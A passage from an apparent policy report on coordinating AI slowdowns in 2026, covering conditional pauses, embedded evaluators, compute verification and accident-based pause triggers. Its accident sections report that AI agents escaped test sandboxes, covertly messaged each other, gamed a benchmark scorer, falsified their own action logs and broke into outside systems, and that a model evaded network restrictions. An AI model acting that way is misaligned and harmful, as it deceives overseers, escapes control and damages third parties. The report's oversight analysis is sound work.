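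The scheme thus turns a capability trigger at one company into an external trigger at all the others. Today, a developer that finds a danger in its own model may have to stop while its rivals carry on. Under coordinated pausing the rivals stop too, so the developer loses less of its competitive position and has more reason to test honestly.

Sharing results also makes it more likely that somebody will notice a danger. Suppose four companies have similar models with the same dangerous ability, and each company's tests have an independent 50 percent chance of finding it. The chance that at least one finds it is 1 − 0.5⁴, or about 94 percent. But false alarms add up in the same way. If each company has a 5 percent chance of wrongly failing a safe model, there is about a 19 percent chance that a false alarm stops all four. The tests are also not fully independent, because models that recognise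 tests may fool several companies at once.

Alaga and Schuett describe four versions. In the first and loosest, companies pause voluntarily under public pressure. In the second, they sign an agreement to pause. In the third, a single auditor tests every company's models, which settles who the arbiter is and makes the results easier to compare. In the fourth, the law requires companies to test and to pause. They consider the idea promising but warn of practical and legal obstacles, especially competition law.

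Even with an agreement, it would be hard to decide which work counts as related. If one company's model fails a test of whether it would help someone make biological weapons, the others might reasonably stop training models on biology. It is less obvious that they should stop work on a coding model, but a narrow definition of related work would let them continue almost everything.

### A pledge for researchers and a rule for the leader

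Another design is for researchers instead of companies. Signers pledge to stop work only if a set number of colleagues at every lab also sign, so nobody risks a career by stopping alone. The Heidelberg experiments with conditional offers worked similarly, except that a computer carried out the offers.

Requiring N people at *every* lab to sign reassures signatories that they will not hand the lead to a rival, but it also means that a shortfall at one lab stops the pledge from taking effect. If N is 100 and there are five labs, 500 signatures at each of four labs and 99 at the fifth would not be enough. A lab could block the pledge by discouraging its staff from signing. Keeping the names secret until every lab reached the threshold would help protect signatories from their employers, but someone trusted would have to check the names.

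A larger N would make it harder for the labs to carry on without the people who leave, but it would also make the pledge less likely to take effect. More than a thousand employees signed the July statement, but their willingness to sign a request to the government is little evidence of how many would give up their work. A strike by researchers would also put less pressure on the labs as AI systems took over more of the research.

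Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the teaching organisation fast.ai, has suggested a rule for whichever developer ranks first. Such a rule can be written without naming companies in advance, and the duty passes to any developer that takes the lead. A public ranking could also quickly show which developer the rule applied to.

The effect of such a rule depends on what the leader must do. Suppose the leader may not train a more capable model until someone overtakes it. If the leader's model scores 100, a rival can release one that scores 101, which frees the first company to aim for 102. The companies would stay close together, but their models would keep getting more capable. Armstrong and colleagues' model suggests that such a close race can itself be dangerous. Slowing the whole field would also require a rule for the company in second place.

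Ranking first would also become a burden, so a company might keep its best model private to appear second. The ranking would then have to cover internal models, which would make the rule much less simple.

### Whether the statements cost anything

A company can safely promise almost anything if the promise depends on a condition that will never be met. If keeping a promise would cost $10 billion, the expected cost is $10 million when the condition has a one in a thousand chance of being met, and $5 billion when the chance is one half. A pledge to pause only if every country agrees is much closer to the first case.

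But the chance depends partly on what the companies do. Embedded evaluators would make it easier to confirm that a rival had slowed down, so a company that admits them makes it harder to excuse its own failure to slow down. Anthropic's commitment to admit them is better evidence of sincerity than its stated expectation that it would slow down. A company that stated the same expectation but resisted inspection would deserve much less trust.

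Critics also suspect the leaders of wanting to freeze the field while they are ahead. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for pacing. Karpf allows that the concern may be genuine, but questions whether the industry should be permitted to police itself. If every company waited equally long, the leader would stay ahead and could keep earning money from the best model.

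The replies in September count somewhat against this suspicion. Altman and Musk compete with Anthropic and would have had reason to object to a plan that locked in its lead. But a company that fears falling further behind might also welcome a freeze. Anthropic's 14-day wait also puts the burden on the company in front. Karpf's question about who should decide is still a good one, whatever the companies' motives. Amodei's proposed law partly answers it by giving the decision to public agencies.

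Constantin's *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (2026) reports that David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, told the two companies to slow down without asking for anything in return. Sacks also argues there that product liability should discipline AI instead of a system of official approval. In a post quoted by Berkowitz, he wrote that if OpenAI and Anthropic would not slow down voluntarily, their proposal was "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to shape the rules in their own favour.

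Refusing a dare to slow down alone does not show that a company is insincere, because in a prisoner's dilemma even a company that sincerely wants everyone to slow down will refuse to do so alone. Accepting the dare is better evidence, since an insincere company would be unlikely to take on the disadvantage. By November Anthropic had partly accepted it, with a delay and a wait that did not depend on the government or on rivals.

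Others want a company to go much further on its own, a proposal they call SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness". The writer Scott Alexander argued against it in November. Häggström lists Zvi Mowshowitz and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, among those who replied in its favour. Häggström considers it an obvious moral principle that anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay or avoid doing so, whatever others do.

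That principle is persuasive if one company stopping alone would delay the disaster. If its rivals carry on, the delay is no longer than the leading company's advantage over the next one, which is probably a few months. Most of the benefit would have to come from the effect on everyone else. The LessWrong case for a unilateral pause is that it would serve as an alarm, which people would believe because it was so expensive. A company that gave up billions of dollars would show governments and rivals that it took the danger seriously, and might persuade them that they were in an assurance game after all.

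Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic's efforts push its competitors to race, so stopping might slow them down as well. Anthropic's main reply is that it needs to stay near the front to improve the industry's practices. But Amodei concedes that a company can still do this without leading, though less powerfully. This weakens the case against slowing enough to fall into second place, but it does less to support a complete stop, after which the company might soon have little influence on how others build AI.

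## What can be checked about a rival AI developer

A pledge to slow down if rivals do is of little use unless somebody can tell whether they have. Anyone can see that a rival has released a model, but Anthropic's strictest commitments depend on how much of a rival's research is now done by AI, which hardly anyone outside that company can see.

### From public releases to automated research

The table ranks seven facts that a trigger might use, starting with the easiest to confirm. The times are rough.

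| Fact | Who can observe it | How soon | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A public release | Anyone | The same day | Very little, though people may dispute whether a limited preview counts |
| A published safeguard | Anyone | The same day | The company may not do what its document promises |
| Rank on a benchmark (a standard test) | Independent testers | Days or weeks after release | Rankings change with the choice of tests and leave out unreleased models |
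| Strength of the safeguards in use | Staff, and testers who try to break them | Weeks or months | Testers may miss a weakness or a hidden safeguard |
| An unreleased model | Staff and evaluators inside the company | Often months, when the company discloses it | The company chooses what to disclose, and leaks may be wrong |
| A training run in progress | Staff and evaluators inside the company | From outside, perhaps never | A busy data centre may be doing other work |
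| AI's contribution to AI research | Staff and evaluators inside the company | Months | Experts with the same data disagree about its size |

A trigger based on a public release is hard to dispute, but a rival can avoid setting it off by keeping its best model to itself. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on models that companies use internally, points out that a company can give its own staff privileged access to such a model and use it to automate AI research. A better trigger might be the date a model becomes available to most of a company's employees, though only someone with inside access can confirm that date. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), METR found it especially useful when studying Anthropic because the date puts released and unreleased models on the same timeline.

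Benchmark ranks may become less useful as triggers. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. In tests of safeguards, one successful attack shows that a safeguard can be broken, but even a hundred failed attacks are weaker evidence that it is secure, because the testers may not have been good enough.

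### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator is an outside specialist who works inside an AI company with much the same access as an employee. In his September essay, Amodei wrote that these evaluators would check that the company follows its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess both the finished products and how the company trains its models. They would have offices, access badges and company laptops, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Amodei considers them the key to verifying any promise to slow down.

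Outside testers used to see a model only shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the breach of Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. These tests also reveal little about the developer, such as whether it monitors the model everywhere it runs.

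Early in 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI tried a limited form of inside access. They gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw text the models produced while reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

Anthropic went further in October. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had started to give a METR team employee-like access and that METR would publish its risk assessments. Six METR employees received company equipment and a place to work, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which studies biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. One of Anthropic's conditions for independence is that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess.

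METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives the best idea so far of what a rival could learn from this kind of access. Between August 12 and October 29, METR examined internal training metrics and benchmark scores for unreleased models, and interviewed researchers. It did not ask to try the models itself, and Anthropic could decline individual requests. Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

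Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say where a redaction mattered, but it acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". According to Brinsa, Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, defended the redactions by saying that publishing the details could hurt the company commercially and help its rivals speed up. That is a reasonable worry for a company that wants the whole field to slow down, but the redactions leave rivals with little means of checking METR's conclusions.

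These terms were still better than some earlier ones. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was a lighter review of another part of Anthropic's August risk report. It disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, though the company made no redactions.

### OpenAI's pilots

Altman promised in September that OpenAI would match Anthropic's offer. On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots with four organisations.

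| Organisation | Task | Some of the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| METR | Look for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for success) | METR sets its own priorities within an agreed scope |
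| Transluce | Assess how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks from early December, with no payment from OpenAI |
| Goodfire | Analyse the inner workings of models to help monitor training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

The pilots fall short of what Altman promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive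 conversation.

OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators, and that they can ask to speak to other employees. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of partners. He thinks the pilots may satisfy the White House accord, in which companies agreed to work with outside evaluators, but not Altman's pledge.

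The limits on publication matter more than the missing messages to anyone relying on a reciprocal pledge. Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it is not allowed to publish any results about such models. A rival trying to find out whether OpenAI had slowed down would therefore learn nothing from that part of the work. The full findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

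Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Transluce will also report which requests for access OpenAI declined. These rights make it harder for a company to hide a problem by quietly withholding evidence.

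### The comparison with bank supervision

Amodei points to banking as a precedent. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a US federal regulator, keeps teams of examiners inside the largest national banks. The law lets them examine all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath, and the regulator can order a bank to change its practices. An evaluator at an AI company has only the access that the company grants. OpenAI, for example, approves the individual Transluce staff who come in and decides whether to give them more access.

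Even strong supervisory powers do not guarantee a good result. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 open warnings from its supervisors. The Federal Reserve concluded in its own review that supervisors had not fully appreciated the bank's weaknesses and had not done enough to make it fix the ones they found.

Bank supervisors also have a different purpose from evaluators who check a reciprocal pledge. Supervisors keep most of what they learn about a bank confidential and can protect depositors without telling other banks anything, whereas the evaluators have to reassure competitors.

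So far, evaluators mostly tell a company's rivals only what they tell the public. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that companies find it very hard, socially and legally, to share detailed information with competitors in private. METR now has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it could in principle tell each whether the other had kept a promise. But METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality and limits the most sensitive kind to separate groups within the organisation. Both companies would have to agree in advance on what METR could tell the other.

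Evaluators would also need a promise definite enough to check. Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach, argues that companies' claims about safety are too vague for anyone to verify or disprove, and that evaluators should concentrate on producing and publishing evidence. This vagueness is a serious problem for a clause that depends on a rival's "strong argument" that its models are safe. A promise to wait 60 days before using a new model would be much easier to check, since an evaluator with access to the company's records could confirm the dates.

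### How inspectors could check the use of computing power

Countries that distrust each other may not want to rely on evaluators a company has invited. Most plans for checking compliance with an international agreement start with AI chips, because frontier developers need thousands of them and few companies can make them.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) sets out a draft agreement to be led by the United States and China. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favours halting the development of superintelligence. The draft limits training by the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that a run uses. It bans runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. The upper limit is low, about a quarter of what DeepSeek-R1,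 a Chinese model from early 2025, used.

Inspectors would trace a rival's existing AI chips through sales records, mandatory reporting, intelligence work, surprise inspections and whistleblowers, and would track new ones from the factory. A chip could also help confirm its location by replying to a signal from a computer in a known place. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is at most about 1,000 kilometres away. A cheat can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but cannot make it seem nearer without copying the secret key that identifies it.

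Satellites can photograph data centres and their cooling equipment, and grid records can show how much electricity they use. These methods work well for the largest sites. Suppose each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, as Nvidia's H100 roughly can, and draws 1.4 kilowatts including cooling. A 100-day run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP needs about 145,000 chips and 200 megawatts, which is hard to hide. A 100-day run that just reaches the draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP needs only about 290 chips and 0.4 megawatts, and its electricity use could pass for that of an ordinary commercial building.

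For this reason, Scher and colleagues would also ban anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored sites. On the same assumptions, 16 chips would take about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. Anyone trying to finish secretly in 100 days would have to link about 18 such clusters.

*Checking the records of training runs.* Once inspectors know where the chips are, they could check what the chips are used for with a method Yonadav Shavit proposed in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Chips would occasionally save a compact record of the model they were training, and the developer would keep a full account of the run. Inspectors would take records from a random sample of chips and repeat parts of the training to see whether the account matched. The sample could be small. If one chip in 100 were doing secret work and its record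 showed this, checking 300 random chips would catch at least one 95 percent of the time (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). The method can't detect work on chips the developer hasn't declared.

One way to check a rival's work is to have its chips attest to what they run. A chip can use a built-in secret key to sign a statement that outsiders can check but not forge. Recent Nvidia chips can already attest to their identity and to some of the software they run, but they do not certify that a job was part of a training run of a certain size. Scher and colleagues want chips that resist tampering and can distinguish training from the ordinary use of a finished model. Reinforcement learning makes that distinction harder, because the model spends much of the run producing answers, as it does for customers. Until chips with both features exist, inspectors would need continuing physical access.

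| Method | What exists in 2026 | What is still a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Chip location | Sales records, export licences and optional location software from Nvidia | An international register that covers nearly all AI chips |
| Satellite and power data | Public estimates of the size of large data centres, such as those from the research group Epoch AI | Routine access to power data under an agreement |
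| Training records | Companies' private records, some of which evaluators have seen | Records that a distrustful rival can test against the chips |
| Hardware attestation | Signed statements about a chip's identity and software | Tamper-resistant proof of what the chip computed |

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, identifies six largely independent approaches to verification, including security features inside chips, separate monitoring devices attached to them, and programmes for whistleblowers. If each approach missed a violation half the time, and their failures were fully independent, all six would miss it less than 2 percent of the time (0.5⁶). But a government that could deceive one kind of inspector might be able to deceive several. No country has accepted such a system as a check on its frontier training runs.

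### Why a slowdown is harder to check than a stop

Under a ban on large training runs, a single large run proves a breach. Under an agreement to slow down, developers may continue large runs, so inspectors have to measure how fast the models are improving. They also need to agree on how fast the models would have improved without the agreement. AI development has no equivalent of the tremor from an underground nuclear test, which instruments in other countries can record.

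METR had inside access at Anthropic, but its estimates of the company's acceleration still had a wide margin of error. In its main analysis, according to Brinsa, scores on a combined benchmark rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other assumptions about task difficulty gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fitted the data about equally well. The team would not have been surprised if the true figure for Anthropic's overall acceleration were 1.3 or 3.

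Suppose Anthropic had secretly promised a rival to reduce its pace by a fifth. Keeping the promise would have lowered a factor of 1.9 to 1.52, which is still inside the interval, so an evaluator could not have told from these scores whether Anthropic had kept it. More models would narrow the estimate, but waiting for them takes months, and restraint is harder to sustain when a broken promise takes a long time to discover.

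Counting a rival's chips would not fully reveal its progress, because developers also improve the algorithms they use to train models. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, a training run limited to 10²⁴ FLOP would reach a level of performance that had needed about 23 times as much computing power (2⁴·⁵) three years earlier. Inspectors who checked only the number of chips and the size of the run would miss this improvement.

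METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation for Anthropic's acceleration. It estimated that AI probably accounted for about 80 percent of the increase by October 2026, though it was very unsure of that figure. An inspector who had counted only Anthropic's chips would probably have missed the change that worried Amodei enough to call for a slowdown.

Scher and colleagues accept that limiting training is not enough and would also prohibit research that advances AI towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. Researchers can work out a new method on paper and test it with far fewer chips than a frontier run needs, so checking the research ban would depend heavily on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. These are more intrusive than counting chips and more likely to miss something. A complete halt to AI development is therefore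 easy to check only for large training runs. Scher and colleagues think their plan would have been sufficient if countries had adopted it in 2025, but warn that advances in AI could weaken it.

The caps on research computing and the fixed waiting periods that Lifland and Amodei propose have an advantage over a promise of slower progress, because an evaluator could tell whether the developer had complied. Either measure might still slow progress less than intended.

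### Confirming a fact without revealing the rest

The evidence that would most reassure a rival is often also the most useful to it. To prove that a training run stayed within a limit, a company might have to reveal how much computing power it used, for how long and on what data. Anthropic says it cannot share computing and training information publicly, and Scher and colleagues list the risk of leaks as a drawback of their agreement.

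The simplest remedy is to let a trusted evaluator see everything and tell the rival only whether the company complied. This needs no new technology, but the parties should agree on the question in advance, because a rival that can keep asking questions could work out confidential details from the answers. Ten yes-or-no questions, each halving the possible values of a secret number, can narrow them by a factor of 1,024.

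Cryptography can reduce the need for trust. A company can publish a short digital fingerprint of its training records, which reveals nothing useful about them. If inspectors see the records later, they can recalculate the fingerprint and confirm that nobody has altered the records since. The technique takes little computation and is already common, but it cannot show that the records were true when the company made the fingerprint.

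Inspectors could test that by repeating part of the training on a sealed computer that both sides had examined and that reported only whether the results matched. Each side would still worry that the other had tampered with the machine. A zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical method of proving a statement without revealing the information behind it, could in theory remove the need for this machine. The method works for smaller calculations but has so far required far too much computation for a frontier training run.

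Companies could also agree to delay disclosing the evidence. A developer might publish the fingerprint at once, let an evaluator confirm compliance within days, and release the underlying figures a year later, when they would be much less useful to a competitor. Rivals would have to rely on the evaluator until the figures came out, but could then check whether it had been right.

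## AI accidents as triggers

An accident can be easier to confirm than the pace of a rival's research, because its victims may have their own evidence. Hugging Face announced a break-in on July 16, 2026, five days before OpenAI announced that its AI agents were responsible. The case shows how an accident at one company can prompt action both there and at its rivals.

### The break-in of July 2026

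The agents were taking an internal test of hacking skill. Each worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, and OpenAI had not meant them to reach the internet or each other. It had also left out many of the safeguards in its public products. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the activity came from a research model that the company never planned to release. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and some tasks may have had no solution. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat. They exploited flaws in shared software to leave each other messages and get online, then searched other companies' systems for help.

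On July 9 an agent took over an application that a customer was running on Modal Labs, a cloud computing company. Modal's technology chief said in Axios' *Second OpenAI agent incident tied to cybersecurity testing benchmark* (2026) that the agents had not compromised Modal's platform. Over the next few days the agents got into Hugging Face's servers and took some private data. They then returned to OpenAI's internal network and gained full control of a research cluster. A security alert exposed them on July 19, and OpenAI linked them to the Hugging Face breach the next day.

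OpenAI invited two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, to investigate, and they spent six days at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. Most were trying to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Agents also worked on falsifying the records of their own actions. About 7 percent of the transcripts the investigators examined contained some false output, all of it small in scale. Investigators of future accidents may have to work from records that the agents have altered.

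OpenAI excluded its safeguards, its response and the later attack on its own network from the investigation. It could also redact anything that wasn't already public, though METR reported no important redactions beyond those it noted. The investigation produced a good account of what the agents did, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI took so long to notice.

According to OpenAI's own account, one of its teams saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem on July 5 did not know how significant this was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that a monitoring tool had raised an alert on June 27. After July 5, OpenAI repaired the affected software and restarted the tests, but by July 8 the agents were exchanging messages again.

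### What OpenAI stopped

OpenAI suspended research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then let the runs resume one at a time under stricter isolation. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned run of this kind was still on hold on August 26. Experts told Fortune (2026) that the computing power for the investigation alone had probably cost between $4 million and $15 million.

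Neither of OpenAI's August posts names the person or committee that ordered the pause. In Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to stop training, but no published commitment seems to have required it, and OpenAI cited none. ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) quotes a post in which Altman wrote that the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards but that OpenAI "will act unilaterally in the meantime".

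OpenAI did have a written rule that applied to Astra, which took no part in the break-in. In early August, OpenAI slowed Astra's development because its Preparedness Framework required this for a model with Astra's hacking ability, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI gave both Astra and the break-in as reasons for the two-week pause, so outsiders cannot tell how much work it would have paused for the accident alone.

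As a condition for restarting, OpenAI wanted to use smaller runs to test its safeguards and gather more evidence that its models were aligned before starting its largest run. It did not specify how much evidence would be enough, but it set a more precise rule for future alerts. When a monitor raises the most serious kind, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

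On September 20 another research model got around its network restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it manually. If the 30-minute rule covered this alert, OpenAI exceeded the limit by about two hours.

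OpenAI then paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models until it had checked its fixes and attacked its own defences again. It had resumed training by October 24, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), about four weeks after it announced the pause. The September escape did far less damage than the July break-in but led to a pause about twice as long as the two-week summer halt in reinforcement learning. Rivals could not have predicted either pause from a published rule.

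### How other developers responded

Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had also hacked outside systems. ABC News reports that in those cases the companies had given the models internet access, deliberately or by mistake, whereas OpenAI's agents had escaped from a closed test. Neither company is known to have paused training because of OpenAI's accident.

In his September call for a slowdown, Amodei argued that every frontier developer should act as if the accident had been its own. He accepted that nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

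There is a good technical case for Amodei's view that a company should treat another's accident as its own. OpenAI blamed the accident partly on agents that cheated to earn rewards, persisted with impossible tasks and adopted goals from other agents. Its rivals also train agents by rewarding success, so an accident at OpenAI is evidence about their models too. But Amodei did not specify what a company should stop after another's accident, or for how long. Anthropic did accept embedded evaluators and later delayed a training run, though Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay.

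### What the law requires after an accident

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures "without undue delay", as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The code of practice sets deadlines of five days for a cybersecurity breach and 15 for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, according to TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) gives a limit of two days for the most severe incidents.

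The European rules also call for a review. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template based mainly on the code, commits a developer to updating its risk report on a model after serious incidents or near misses that undermine the original assessment. These can involve "this model or similar ones", so a rival's accident can count. The developer must also reassess the whole framework at least once a year, or sooner after material changes. Work stops only if the developer then judges the risk unacceptable. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand access to models and order recalls, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), but an accident does not trigger these powers automatically.

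The Act and the code might not have covered the July case. TNW points out that the Act's duties begin when a model goes on the market, and the model mainly responsible was never released. Misbehaviour that causes no concrete harm also has no obvious deadline.

California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or less time if death or injury is imminent, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). Most of the incidents the law lists involve actual harm, such as a loss of control that injures or kills someone. The law also covers some dangerous deception by models, but only when it happens outside tests. At a hearing in August, a state official said the break-in "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local.

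New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents, The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (2026). CalMatters (2025) had expected legislators to rewrite the act largely to match California's law. A similar Illinois law, SB 315, also takes effect at the start of 2027. It will require yearly independent audits from 2028, the law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

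| Rule | Report | Review | Halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the incident | Yes, sometimes even after another developer's accident | Only if the developer finds the risk unacceptable or the Commission steps in |
| California's SB 53 | Within 15 days, or sooner if lives are in danger | None known | None known |
| New York's RAISE Act (from 2027) | Within 72 hours | None known | None known |
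| Illinois's SB 315 (from 2027) | Similar to the other states' laws | Yearly audits from 2028, with or without an accident | None known |

### A sample clause

To follow Amodei's advice, a developer would need a rule that it and its rivals could apply on the day of an accident. The draft below is for a group of companies to sign together, and its numbers are only examples.

| Part | Draft text |
|---|---|
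| Severity | In a *near miss*, an AI agent crosses a boundary that its developer set but harms no outsider. In a *serious accident*, agents take control of an outsider's system without permission or cost outsiders at least $1 million. A *severe accident* kills someone or costs outsiders at least $100 million. |
| Whose accidents count | Any signatory's, whether the model is public or internal and whether it is in use or under test, provided that no person directed the harmful act. |
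| Cause | An investigator whom the signatories appointed in advance chooses what to examine. It reports the basic facts within 10 days and the probable cause within 60. |
| Automatic response | After a near miss, the developer stops that run and informs the investigator within 72 hours. Within a day of discovering a serious accident, it stops all training and testing that gives tools to models at least as capable as the one involved. The other signatories stop the same kind of work within three days. After a severe accident, all of them also stop training more capable models. |
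| Restart condition | The developer at fault resumes when the investigator confirms that it has fixed the cause and that its monitoring can catch and shut down the same behaviour in a live drill. The others resume after 14 days, unless the investigator finds that they share the weakness. |

A threshold based on measured harm is harder to dispute than one based on how alarming an event seems, which is also why the World Bank tied its pandemic bonds to measured figures. The draft counts only outsiders' losses. If it also counted the developer's own costs, OpenAI's spending on its investigation would have passed the $1 million threshold in July. But a company could then stay below the threshold by investigating less. Taking control of an outsider's system counts regardless of the losses, because they can take months to add up.

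The two deadlines for establishing the cause follow METR's advice, as reported by The Decoder. A full investigation could take weeks or months, because it would examine whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour and whether the planned fixes would work. A narrower one could establish much sooner which models were involved and which safeguards were on. Work has to stop before either investigation is finished, because otherwise it would continue while nobody knew what had gone wrong.

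The investigator chooses its own scope because of what happened in August. David Krueger, a researcher at the University of Montreal, told Nolan that METR's access was "entirely at OpenAI's discretion" and that such groups want to stay on good terms with a company. The live drill is included because OpenAI's automatic shutdown failed in September.

### Applying the clause to July

The accident became serious on July 9, when an agent took over the application on Modal. OpenAI did not discover this until July 19 or 20. The clause would have required OpenAI to stop the relevant work by about July 21 and its rivals to stop by about July 24. By then the attack on Hugging Face was over. The clause would have stopped similar work at the other companies for at least two weeks, and none of them is known to have done this. It might also have kept OpenAI's work on hold for longer, since METR did not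 publish its findings until August 26, and they did not cover the fixes.

The rule on near misses could have applied earlier. The team that saw agents reaching the internet in late May, about six weeks before the break-in, would have had to stop the run and inform the investigator. But the rule depends on someone recognising a near miss. OpenAI's staff had the evidence, but the people who needed to know didn't learn how important it was.

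A rule that counts three near misses of the same kind within 90 days as a serious accident would also help. An investigator who received reports of the late May activity, the June 27 alert and the July 5 problem could have connected them even though OpenAI's leaders did not. The tests would then have stopped around July 6, three days before the agents reached Modal. It is easy to write a rule that fits a known case, so this is only modest evidence that it would catch the next one.

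### Objections

An accident trigger takes effect only after something has gone wrong. If people cannot regain control after the first serious accident, the trigger is useless, so it can only supplement tests of what a model can do. It is most useful if small accidents come before large ones, as they did in 2026. Krueger warned that people keep treating the problem as something to work out later, and that next time the AI will be smarter.

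Setting the threshold is also difficult. California's threshold mostly requires death or injury, and the July break-in did not meet it. A low threshold can cause too many pauses. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that UK AISI recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic's and OpenAI's models in its cyber tests. If each had triggered a separate two-week pause across the industry, the pauses would have totaled 38 weeks. The draft avoids this by making a near miss stop only one run, although its rule about three near misses in 90 days could still cause frequent pauses at first.

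The most serious objection to using accidents as triggers is that companies may conceal them. Agents apparently belonging to OpenAI spent about two months using a little-used German programming wiki as a message board. Nolan reports that OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters had published the story, and that unnamed employees said executives had pressed them to keep quiet for weeks. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone and said the industry had no standard for disclosing such incidents. OpenAI did not face an automatic pause at the time, so bad publicity may have been reason enough for silence, and the threat of a pause would give companies another reason.

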